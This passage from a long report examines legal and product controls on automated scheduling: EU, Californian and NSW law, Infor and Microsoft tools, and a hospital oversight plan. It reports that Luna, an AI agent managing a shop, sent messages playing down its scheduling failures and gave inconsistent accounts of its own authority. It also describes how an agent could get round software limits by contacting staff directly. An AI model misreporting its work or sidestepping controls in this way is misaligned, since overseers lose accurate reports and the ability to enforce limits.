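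The directive makes no exception for fraud, so a person has to block a courier's account even if it is stolen at 3 am. The number of cases also affects how well people can check them. Foodinho's 53,861 blocks in Italy in 2022 come to about 148 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take nearly 25 hours of work a day. At one minute each, one person could review them all in two and a half hours, but would not have time to call the riders. The directive sets no minimum time per case, so courts will probably still have to decide whether a reviewer had any real influence.

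The same rule covers "any other decision of equivalent detriment", a phrase the directive does not define. When Deliveroo's ranking cut a rider from 40 bookable hours a week to one or two, the rider kept the account but lost most of the work. The rider could argue that this was as bad as a suspension. The platform could reply that nobody can rank thousands of riders by hand every week. A court could accept both points by requiring a person to approve the largest drops and leaving the rest of the ranking to the software.

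### Reviewing a decision and stopping the system

Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must name a contact person who can discuss the reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it can't.

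The deadline for that correction runs from the original decision, not from the request for a review. If a platform refuses on 1 March to pay a courier for a delivery, and the courier asks for a review on 11 March, the platform has until 25 March to reply but only until 15 March to correct a mistake. Estonia's law seems to avoid this problem. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports that platforms there have 14 days to respond to a request by reversing the error or paying compensation.

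The directive also requires platforms to prevent similar decisions in future, because correcting one courier's pay does not change the software. The necessary steps may include modifying the system or, "if appropriate", ending its use. The same duty applies if the platform's own checks reveal a high risk of discrimination.

Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Under a weekly booking system like Deliveroo's, riders could go through 104 booking rounds between evaluations. If a platform's daily oversight finds a breach, it must not wait for the next evaluation to act. But the platform initially decides whether stopping the system is appropriate, and Article 10 does not require it to suspend the system while it investigates.

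Data protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern personal data. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

### How many countries met the deadline

A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted three countries that had done so by late November: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) put the number at four on 3 December. The Hungarian news site 444, which drew on the same reporting, names Lithuania as the fourth. Lithuania's parliament passed its law on 1 December, after the Human Rights Watch count.

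tv3.lt's *Pavežėjams ir kurjeriams*, a Lithuanian report on the vote, counted fewer countries. It described Slovakia as the only country to have implemented the directive so far and Lithuania as the second. It does not explain why it left out Italy and Estonia, but it may have relied on older information or counted only laws that had taken effect. Italy's new rules, for example, were not due to start until the deadline, according to Pala (2026), *Italy publishes draft legislation implementing the EU Platform Work Directive*.

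The count of four is generous because it includes Lithuania, which passed its law on time but seems to have missed the directive's 2 December deadline for bringing it into force. The headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio* dates the changes from January, and tv3.lt reports that Lithuanian authorities will impose fines only from 2028.

Among the countries that acted, Estonia adopted the minimum the directive allows, after lobbying by the platforms Bolt and Wolt. The chairman of the Lithuanian parliament's human rights committee said his country had gone slightly further, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*.

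According to 444, about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). A courier in Germany generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but German courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can, and the GDPR still applies.

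The European Commission can take governments that are late in carrying out a directive to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform rules, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them. India's repeated postponements of its pilot-rest rules created a similar incentive to wait.

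### Does the AI Act cover an ordinary scheduler?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 can apply to shops, hospitals and other ordinary employers. Its strictest duties concern the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. These include AI used to monitor and evaluate workers, to make decisions affecting the terms of work relationships, promotion or termination, and to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics".

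A hospital scheduler that uses only nurses' qualifications and the hours they have offered to work may not count as AI under the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A solver doesn't clearly fit either description, because people write its rules but it searches for the answer. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude some established kinds of mathematical optimisation from the definition. A program like the one in Suita, with rules and weights set by hand, may therefore fall outside the Act.

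If the hospital's scheduler does count as AI, the wording of Annex III helps determine whether it is high-risk. The hours a nurse offers are hard to describe as a personal trait. A qualification is closer to one, but if every qualification counted, the entry would cover almost any system that matches people to work, and its limiting words would have little purpose. On this reading, the scheduler is not high-risk.

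There is also a good argument that Annex III covers the scheduler. It applies to decisions affecting the terms of a work relationship, and the schedule determines the monthly income of a nurse paid by the hour. If working hours count as terms, the scheduler is high-risk whatever data it uses. The narrower reading seems better, because the broader one would make the separate words about allocating tasks largely redundant. But an employer that relies on the narrower reading takes a legal risk until a court or regulator settles the point.

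Small changes to the data can alter the answer, assuming that the system counts as AI.

| What the scheduler uses | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Qualifications and the hours workers offer | Probably not high-risk, but open to dispute |
| Availability inferred from shifts workers accepted in the past | High-risk, because it uses individual behaviour |
| A prediction of who will call in sick | High-risk, because it predicts individual behaviour |
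| Each worker's sales per hour | High-risk, because it uses individual performance |

If a software update starts to learn workers' availability, an employer could move from the first row to the second without noticing. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which would include one that predicts who will call in sick.

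### The duty to provide a way to stop

Of the four laws, the AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse a result, and can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means that halts it in a safe state. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends.

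Stopping a scheduler does not by itself create a safe state, so a sensible reading of Article 14 would require that the last valid schedule stay available and that staff be able to change it by hand. The Act does not state this explicitly, and a supplier could argue that its product is safe once it stops issuing new assignments.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. This is the clearest duty to suspend in the four laws. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the AI Act does not expressly protect overseers from dismissal.

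Employers were due to follow these rules from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The rules will generally cover a system already in use by that date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A supermarket that installs a high-risk scheduler in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the controls in Article 14.

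No EU law gives all workers the rights that the Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps. In December 2025 the European Parliament voted to ask the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers. The vote does not bind employers, because the Commission must first make a formal proposal, and the Parliament and national governments must then agree on it. EU countries may extend the platform rules to other workers on their own, but Eurofound reports that Germany does not currently plan to.

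### When California's law covers a scheduling tool

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the result (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

If Ana worked in California, the law would not entitle her to an explanation or review of her 06:00 shift. But SB 947 would apply if the scheduling software lowered her attendance score for arriving late and her manager gave her a formal warning because of that score. A legal commentary in The National Law Review (2026) explains that these rules cover a tool an employer bought for scheduling once its scores or recommendations inform discipline or dismissal.

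Two other prohibitions could apply to the schedule itself. Employers may not use an automated system to violate labour or safety laws, including local ones. An employer whose scheduling software gives someone a short rest between shifts without the consent and extra pay required by Los Angeles's predictable-scheduling law could therefore also face a $500 penalty under SB 947. Employers also may not use such a system to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and take adverse action against them for it, for example by forecasting who will take protected sick leave and giving them fewer shifts.

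Either prohibition applies only if the scheduler meets the law's definition of an automated decision system, which requires it to use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces a person's judgement. A scheduler built on a statistical forecast of customers has a fair chance of meeting that definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a solver that follows only hand-written rules.

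SB 947 does not define a disciplinary decision, so it is less clear whether the human check applies when software cuts the shifts of people with low scores. A worker who loses ten hours a week after two late arrivals would reasonably see it as punishment, while the employer might describe it as matching reliable staff to busy shifts. If courts accept the employer's description, employers could avoid the check by cutting hours instead of issuing a warning.

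### What the Californian reviewer has to check

If the reviewer finds the system's result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that result to discipline or dismiss the worker, though it may still act on other evidence. If the employer disciplines or dismisses the worker relying primarily on the system, it must tell the worker in writing that a human corroborated the result and whom to contact.

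SB 947 allows the reviewer to check the result against the same data that produced it. Suppose the software moved Ana's start from 07:00 to 06:00 overnight without her seeing the change. The time clock shows that she arrived at 07:00, so someone who checks only the schedule and the clock will agree that she was an hour late. Talking to her would reveal why. The commentary in The National Law Review advises comparing the result with at least one other source, but the law does not require it.

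It also does not define "primarily". An employer might avoid having a reviewer corroborate an attendance score by claiming that the score was only one of several reasons for a dismissal. The rule on the burden of proof makes this claim harder to sustain, because once a worker's side shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A second article in The National Law Review (2026) predicts litigation over the word "primarily".

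SB 947 gives reviewers less protection than the EU directive gives overseers. It prohibits retaliation against employees who use their rights or help enforce the law, but it does not specifically cover a reviewer who keeps rejecting the software's results. That reviewer could argue that rejecting them helps enforce the law.

SB 947 does not require an employer to switch off a faulty system on its own initiative. The state's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, and courts can issue injunctions. Workers cannot sue under the law for lost wages, which a third article in The National Law Review (2026) criticises as a serious weakness. A $500 civil penalty does very little for a worker who wrongly loses a job.

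### The broader bill that failed

California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 7, in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad. SB 7 would have required employers to give workers advance notice of tools used in decisions about schedules, assignments and discipline, a requirement that SB 947 dropped.

The objection is partly right, because workers who receive notices about every piece of office software will soon stop reading them. But without any notice, Ana may not know that software wrote her schedule, and then she has no reason to ask who set its rules. A shorter notice covering only tools that affect pay, hours or job security would have answered much of the objection.

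The bill's scope also narrowed in 2026. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, describes a March version that covered "deactivation", the usual word for closing a platform worker's account, alongside discipline and termination. The final version omits the word from its main rules but keeps it in the clause on the burden of proof. The law protects employees, so it does not cover drivers and couriers who are genuinely self-employed.

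### Scheduling as a safety risk in New South Wales

New South Wales regulates the allocation of work through its workplace safety law. The law's 2026 amendment defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. A solver is an algorithm, so it meets this definition whether or not it counts as AI.

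A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that such a system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk when it allocates work. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), as passed by the lower house, requires businesses to consider the risks of excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance and unlawful discrimination. The general duty is wider than that list, so Ana's seven-hour night could breach it even though her workload that week was normal. The shop would find it hard to argue that a rest rule costing it €4 each time was impracticable.

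The duty falls on the business, and the amendment does not require it to name anyone. McCabes' *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from digital work systems* quotes the minister, Sophie Cotsis, as saying "managers are responsible for the human impact" when a business delegates tasks to an algorithm. Existing safety law requires a company's directors and its most senior managers to exercise due diligence. A shop manager who can see the problem but cannot change the software would not normally have that due diligence duty.

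The amendment also does not give operators the power to override or suspend the system. Existing law lets workers refuse work that would expose them to a serious and immediate risk, and lets inspectors prohibit dangerous activities. A driver told to start after four hours' rest could use the right to refuse, but that right is much harder to use against a roster that wears people down over several months.

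The amendment's most unusual provision lets outsiders inspect the software. Entry permit holders, usually union officials, can require a business to help them examine a system connected with a suspected breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, which the lower house's version did not require. An inspection might show that the system has no rest rule or ignores the end of the previous week, but the permit holder cannot order the business to change the system.

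Most of the amendment had not taken effect by the end of April 2026. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025) records that the upper house changed the bill on 12 February, the lower house accepted the changes that day, and the bill became law on 18 February. Only the provisions needed to prepare guidelines on inspections started then. SafeWork NSW must consult the public and publish those guidelines before the government brings the other duties into force. The inspection power cannot begin until at least a month after publication.

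### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, challenged the assumption behind many of these rules that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people do badly. People tend to trust wrong advice from a computer, and when they depart from its advice, they often do so in the wrong cases.

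His second argument is that if reviewers can't reliably catch mistakes, requiring them gives everyone a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will check its results, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that person. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes that person's position.

Green wrote about governments, but his argument fits Uber's two reviewers well. California's law seems the most vulnerable to it. An employer can have a manager compare a score with the data behind it and then notify the worker that a human corroborated the result. The notice may discourage the worker from challenging a decision that nobody examined properly.

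Khan and Bernhardt (2025), in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*, find that American bills differ widely in their rules on human review. Some require only that a person review a result, while others let workers reject or override it without fear of discipline. Like the stronger bills, the Platform Work Directive protects overseers. This removes one reason for them to approve everything, but it does not make them better at spotting mistakes. The AI Act requires suppliers to address automation bias in a system's design, though overseers who know about the bias may not overcome it.

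Green proposed moving the main check from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the decision. The directive contains parts of this approach. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing a system, and those with more than 250 workers in a country must pay reasonable costs for an expert to advise the representatives. But the directive does not give the representatives a veto, and platforms evaluate their own systems.

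New South Wales avoids much of the problem by making the business responsible for the risk itself. If rosters still exhaust people and a practicable fix exists, the business cannot satisfy that duty just by showing that a manager approved each roster. But the duty is general and doesn't specify whether a manager may stop the software on the day of a shift.

Green's argument shows that an employer should have to prove that its reviewers catch mistakes, for instance by testing them with decisions it knows are wrong. None of the four laws expressly requires that test. The argument does not show that workers would be better off without human review, because a courier whose account a platform has wrongly blocked needs someone to reopen it, however good the platform's institutions are.

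## The limits and stop controls in current scheduling products and AI agents

An employer can authorise a manager to override or suspend a scheduling system, but that authority has little practical effect if the product lacks these controls or the manager's account cannot use them. Suppliers' technical documentation is good evidence of what a product can do, but not of how well the controls work or how many customers use them. There is little independent evidence on either.

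### A hidden way to opt out

Infor, an American business software company, sells a workforce management product that can assign shifts automatically. Each employee's record has a "System Scheduling Enabled" field, which determines whether the software may assign shifts to that person. Infor's *Managing employee consent for Auto-Assignment* notes that some jurisdictions may require consent before an employer includes someone in automated scheduling, and that employees may have a right to opt out. Employers can use the field to track consent.

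However, Infor hides the field by default. The software also sets the field to "yes" when an employer first imports its staff records, according to Infor's *Automated decisions and profiling in Workforce Management*. The employer can change the import default through a technical parameter, and an administrator can make the field visible. Until an administrator makes it visible, employees can't use the field to opt out and may not know it exists.

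Suppose an employer imports 1,000 employee records that are all set to "yes" by default, although 30 of those employees would rather have a manager write their shifts. An auditor would count no objections, even though nobody has had the chance to object. A "yes" could mean that an employee agreed, never answered or never saw the question. This is a particular problem for an employer that relies on consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act. A better record would start at "not asked" and store the date of each answer.

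Infor's *Scenario* describes how employees with a user account can change the field, either by editing their own record or by filling in a form the employer has built. A change can have a start and end date, so a parent could opt out for only the school holidays. Infor recommends sending the manager an alert, which makes sense because someone now has to schedule that person by hand. But the manager also learns who opted out, and an employee who depends on that manager for good shifts may decide not to do it.

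Opting out could also leave someone with worse shifts. If the software fills the schedule first, the people it skips get whatever remains. The employer can avoid this by assigning their shifts before the solver runs.

### What Microsoft's solver may change

Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Field Service, for companies that send technicians to customers, has an add-in called Resource Scheduling Optimization that assigns technicians to jobs. *Demystifying Resource Configuration in Dynamics 365 Field Service* (2019), a guide by the consultancy PowerObjects, explains that setting "Optimize Schedule" to "yes" on a technician's record includes that person. The add-in leaves technicians out until someone includes them, which is the reverse of Infor's import default, but the setting records the employer's choice, not the technician's consent.

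The customer also chooses which jobs and technicians the solver covers, and what it optimises. Microsoft's *Get started with the Resource Scheduling Optimization Add-in* describes a run that repeats daily and schedules work up to 48 hours ahead. During a run, the solver can create, change or delete bookings. For customers who don't want bookings deleted, Microsoft suggests changing the settings for that type of booking, excluding the bookings from the run or locking them.

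Microsoft's *RSO configuration options* lists three settings for how the solver treats a booking, and their names can mislead administrators. "Optimize" lets the solver move the booking, while "Do Not Move" keeps its technician and arrival time. "Ignore" makes the solver work as if the booking did not exist, so an administrator who chose it to protect confirmed jobs could end up double-booking the technicians.

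Dispatchers can also lock a single booking to a technician, a time, both, or a range of times. In an example from Microsoft's *Understand the booking lock option in Resource Scheduling Optimization*, Bernadette has a job at 9:15 with only the time locked. The solver keeps the time but reassigns the job to Ashley because this frees Bernadette for other work. A dispatcher who had promised Bernadette the job would have needed to lock the technician too.

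Too many locks can make the schedule worse. Microsoft gives the example of a technician who works eight hours a day. A dispatcher locks a one-hour job to him, so an eight-hour job no longer fits and he has only one hour of work that day. An employer could reduce this problem by giving each lock a reason and an expiry date, so that unneeded locks don't accumulate.

If a dispatcher locks a job to a technician who lacks the required skill, the solver keeps the assignment and shows a warning, according to Microsoft's *Maximizing efficiency in Resource Scheduling*. This is useful when the technician's new qualification hasn't been recorded yet, but dangerous if the job is repairing a gas boiler and the technician has no licence. Employers should decide which hard constraints a single dispatcher may override, and overriding a legal requirement should at least need a second person's approval.

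Microsoft's *What’s new in Dynamics 365 Resource Scheduling Optimization (version 3.0.19109.3)* announced better ways to manage and cancel optimisation requests, but cancelling tonight's run does not bring back a booking that last night's run deleted. Before buying a scheduling product, an employer should ask the supplier to apply a bad schedule to a test copy and then restore the earlier one. The test should include a few dispatcher changes made after the bad run.

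The solver's changes are easier to trace if it has its own account, because a log that records the user behind each change can then distinguish them from a dispatcher's. Microsoft's *What's New for Dynamics 365 Resource Scheduling Optimization v1.5.17284.2 Release* (2017) instructs administrators to add the solver as a separate user to a security profile meant for field service administrators. However, this profile gives the solver access to data fields that the company may have closed to its own dispatchers.

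### An "autonomous" agent that waits for approval

Microsoft has since added the Scheduling Operations Agent, which uses Copilot, a chat assistant based on language models. A dispatcher types a request such as "Suggest a schedule", checks the settings, and gets a proposed schedule. The agent changes nothing until the dispatcher selects "Apply", so it has less authority than the older solver, although Microsoft calls it autonomous. According to Microsoft's *Use the Scheduling Operations Agent (preview)*, the dispatcher can compare the old and new schedules on a chart and a map before applying the schedule, and can adjust the settings or cancel.

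Microsoft's Scheduling Operations Agent plans the rest of the current day by default and can look at most 72 hours ahead. Regardless of the dispatcher's settings, it keeps to working hours and breaks and does not move bookings marked "Do Not Move". Microsoft's *Set up the Scheduling Operations Agent (preview)* adds that "Do Not Move" applies if nobody has chosen a setting. A company that neglects the set-up therefore gets an agent that can change very little, whereas neglecting Infor's set-up results in automatic scheduling for everyone the company imported.

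The dispatcher can relax some other limits. A ticked box for matching skills and other characteristics makes the agent drop jobs that don't match the technician, and if the dispatcher unticks it, the agent schedules as if the technician can do any job. Another option drops jobs whose promised time has already passed, so the customer who has waited longest may disappear from the plan. Dispatchers therefore have to check suggested schedules for missing jobs, which are harder to notice than moved ones.

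Reviewing suggestions also takes longer as the agent covers more people. The agent first handled one technician at a time. Microsoft's *Optimize multiple resources with Scheduling Operations Agent* (2026) announced that from 30 June dispatchers could try it on up to five technicians from the schedule board, or 30 through a prepared plan. If each technician has six jobs and a dispatcher spends ten seconds on each job, checking one technician's schedule takes a minute and checking 30 takes half an hour. By then the plan may be out of date. If the agent changed only 20 of the 180 jobs and the screen listed just those, the check would take less than four minutes.

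In its own tests, Microsoft found that the agent always suggested a better schedule than the original, though it sometimes failed to recognise that a request was about scheduling. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because Microsoft scored the schedules on measures similar to those its solver uses, and software that searches for a higher score should usually find one. The tests don't show whether technicians or customers preferred the new schedules.

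The agent is also a preview feature, which Microsoft does not intend for production use. Microsoft says the agent can't run for a technician who is on a break, driving to a job or working on one, which rules out much of an ordinary working day. Customers pay by use, and if their quota runs out, the AI features stop until someone adds more. This could happen when demand is highest, so a company needs a fallback for that too.

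| Control | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Infor: show or hide the opt-out field | Someone with permission to configure the product |
| Infor: opt out | The employee, if the employer has given access; otherwise the employer |
| Microsoft solver: lock one booking | Dispatcher |
| Microsoft agent: choose which types of booking it may move | Administrator |
| Microsoft agent: apply or reject a suggestion | Dispatcher |
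| Microsoft agent: switch it off for everyone | Administrator |

A dispatcher is usually the first to notice a fault and can refuse the agent's suggestions without help. The daily solver run is harder to stop if only administrators can change it and none is on duty at night. *Why Automated Workforce Management is the Future*, Braun's marketing article for the software company Workday, sensibly advises employers to record who can change scheduling rules and why. Employers should also record who can stop the automatic runs.

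### A shop where an AI agent wrote the shifts

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, has given one much more freedom over people's shifts. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a company card and the task of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, hired the staff and decided when they worked.

Luna, the AI that manages a San Francisco boutique, soon made scheduling mistakes. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna got the shop ready for opening but did not schedule any staff. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna lost the schedule the day after opening and emailed every employee asking for someone to come in. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, describes three days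 without scheduled staff. A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting says Luna scheduled too few workers for a weekend peak, then corrected this after discussing it with the team. Some of these reports may describe the same mistake, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Pena that Luna then wrote "a bunch of messages" playing down the problem. Anyone supervising Luna through those messages would have underestimated the problem.

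Luna's descriptions of its own authority need similar caution. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that no human approved first. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that it sought Andon Labs' approval for new opening hours, large purchases and policy changes. But Luna had promised to call the reporter back, and said in the interview that it could not make outgoing calls. When someone online asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, the post gave a few examples instead. An employer needs a log that the software around the agent writes automatically, recording each requested change, the result and the name of anyone who approved it.

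In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but failed to apply it, and it recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs told it to search its stored records for the policy and assess the employee again. The staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Next Web reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but according to Andon Labs' own post it was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. If the lab changed models between April and August, the errors in those two months came from different systems.

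Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). The Ukrainian summary adds that people at the company settle the pay when Luna cancels a shift. These protections kept workers from losing wages to the scheduling mistakes. In an ordinary shop that pays by the hour, three days without shifts could cost workers their pay for those days.

The company also runs a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona. A barista there told AFP that Mona messages him at all hours of the night and does not remember his holiday requests, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. Mona also arranged a delivery for 5 am on a Sunday, though the driver had no key or door code. A woman from Andon Labs lives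 nearby and helps with technical problems, but she rarely visits.

Not every worker minds. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) quotes an employee at the San Francisco shop who called it the easiest job he had ever had. Both trials involve only a handful of workers, and neither compares the agent with a human manager. They show which mistakes can happen but do not measure how often a commercial product would make them.

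### Instructions and limits enforced by software

A language model can change a schedule only by producing a request, such as "assign Ana to Tuesday at 06:00", that other software carries out. An employer can therefore limit the agent by writing a rule such as "give everyone at least 11 hours between shifts" in the model's instructions, or by having the other software refuse any request that breaks the rule.

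The instruction makes the model less likely to make a bad request. The check stops any bad request the model still makes, whether the model misread the instruction, lost track of it in a long conversation or followed a message from someone who wanted a different shift.

Even a small failure rate matters when an agent makes many decisions. If the model breaks the rest rule with probability $p$ each time it could, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in $n$ decisions is

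$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a retail chain's agent makes 5,000 such decisions a week and breaks the rule once in 1,000. The chain can expect five short rests a week, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Better instructions might cut the rate to one in 10,000, but the chain would still have about a 39% chance of a breach each week.

A software check would block all of these if its data were correct. If the recorded end of the previous shift is wrong in 2% of cases, and those errors hide the breach, the original five a week would fall to 0.1, or about one every ten weeks. The chain can correct those records without having to predict how a model will respond to new wording.

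The Stockholm café shows where such a check would help. Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the operational details itself, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Having the messaging software hold everything Mona writes after 20:00 until the next morning would be more reliable than adding an instruction not to message staff at night. Emergency messages could go through a separate route that also alerts a person. Holiday requests could go into a leave calendar that the scheduling software checks before every assignment, so they would no longer depend on Mona's memory.

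Software that refuses bad requests would not have prevented Luna's worst scheduling mistake, because an agent that assigns nobody for three days makes no request to refuse. The shop also needs a program that runs on a daily timer, independently of the agent, to compare the schedule with opening hours and alert a manager if, for example, any shift in the coming week is empty.

An agent can also get around a limit if it can contact staff outside the scheduling software. If the software refuses to give Ana the 06:00 shift, for example, the agent could email her to ask if she could come in at six anyway. Luna did something similar when it emailed all the employees to find someone to work. An employer can tell staff that only shifts in the official schedule count, but someone who wants to please the boss may still turn up. It is safer to make the agent send every request for extra work through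 the scheduling software, where the same rest check applies.

Approval also works best as an account permission. If the agent's account can save a draft but only a manager's account can publish it, the agent can't skip the manager by mistake. The employer could let the agent publish routine swaps itself, within a daily limit like the one American Airlines' trading system needed, and leave late changes to a manager.

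The same reasoning applies to stopping the agent. A manager who types "stop changing the schedule" relies on the model to read and follow the message. Removing the agent account's permission to edit the schedule works even if the model doesn't follow the message, and the agent can still answer questions about existing shifts. The software must also cancel any queued changes, or some will go through after the manager thinks the agent has stopped.

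Staff must be able to keep working when the agent is stopped. The Next Web reports that two customers could not buy anything at Andon Market in June while Luna was offline, because nobody had authorised the staff to take payment. A shop that depends on an agent for its shifts needs at least one person on site who can see the schedule, change it and call someone in.

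## A worked control plan for a hospital group

A hospital group needs people in every building, day and night, who can change shifts when its scheduling system stops, and it must decide in advance what each of them may do. The plan below is an example for an invented group of six English hospitals with 12,000 staff and 5,000 shifts a day. The group's scheduling system drafts monthly rosters, fills empty shifts and proposes late changes. The thresholds and timings are also invented, and a real group would have to replace them with its own measurements.

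### Standards for AI and guidance for rosters

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results don't fit their intended use. It also calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and for a contingency process in case a high-risk system from an outside supplier fails.

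That wording is still current, but NIST is revising the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, among other subjects. The item on defining who oversees an AI system is currently under a heading about workforce diversity, so a hospital that cites it by number should recheck the citation when the revision is published.

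ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. NIST compared its own guidance with the standard's final draft, and matched its call for clearly defined roles in monitoring and review to the draft's clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. The hospital plan therefore assigns a named person and a date to each of those reviews.

Since December 2025, Australian federal agencies have had to name accountable owners for their AI uses under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires a register with each owner's name and email address. The owner must assess the use's impact, monitor the use and repeat the assessment when necessary. These rules don't bind an English hospital, but it can copy them.

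The main English source on rosters is NHS England and NHS Improvement's *E-rostering the clinical workforce* (2020). It recommends a single accountable officer who sits on the board or reports directly to it. But it also makes the director of human resources accountable for keeping the rostering policy up to date, executive directors responsible for the system, and the chief executive and board responsible for rostering overall. A hospital could follow all of this and still have several people who each blame another for a bad roster.

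### One owner or several

In the plan, the accountable owner is the chief operating officer, who sits on the board. Other people make most of the decisions.

| Matter | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | Director of human resources, with the chief nurse and medical director on safe staffing | Whether 11 hours' rest is a hard constraint |
| Data | Head of workforce information | Whether the record of qualifications is fit to use |
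| Daily operation | Head of rostering | How many schedulers work each morning |
| Stopping | The manager on duty at one hospital, or the rostering duty lead for all six | Whether to suspend automatic assignments at 3 a.m. |

If the chief operating officer instead made all these decisions alone, staff would always know whom to ask, and nobody could pass a problem to someone else. But she is also responsible for spending on agency staff, which she could easily cut by shortening staff rest. A separate owner of the rules can refuse to allow that. The chief operating officer would also be the only person who could stop the system, so if she answered her phone on 80% of nights, nobody could stop it on the other 20%.

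Now suppose that the rules, the data and the daily operation each have an owner, but nobody is above those owners. A nurse finishes at one hospital at 23:00, and the software books her at another for 07:00. The rest rule and both hospitals' records are correct, but nobody has connected the two sets of records. Each owner can show that their own part works.

Shared decisions are also slow at night. If three owners had to agree to stop the system, and each independently answered the phone on 80% of nights, the chance of reaching all three would be $0.8^3$, or 51%. If any one of them could stop it alone, the chance of reaching at least one would be $1-0.2^3$, or 99.2%.

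The plan therefore divides the scheduling decisions among different people, makes the chief operating officer accountable for overseeing them and for any gaps between them, and lets whoever is on duty stop the system. The chief operating officer also gets a budget for extra schedulers and a weekly report on staffing shortages, because an airline's accountable manager, who holds a similar post, can still miss a shortage.

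Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies split an owner's accountability between business and technology staff. They can also treat one AI product as a single complex use, with precautions suited to its riskiest part, or as several uses with separate owners. The hospital group chooses a single use. The leave calendar then gets the same scrutiny as late schedule changes, which means more paperwork, but nobody can blame a fault on another owner's part.

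### What the software may do alone

NIST's *Manage* guidance on AI risks includes business rules that limit a system's outputs in certain contexts. In the hospital group, the software around the solver enforces these authority limits.

| Decision | What the system may do alone | Whose approval it needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
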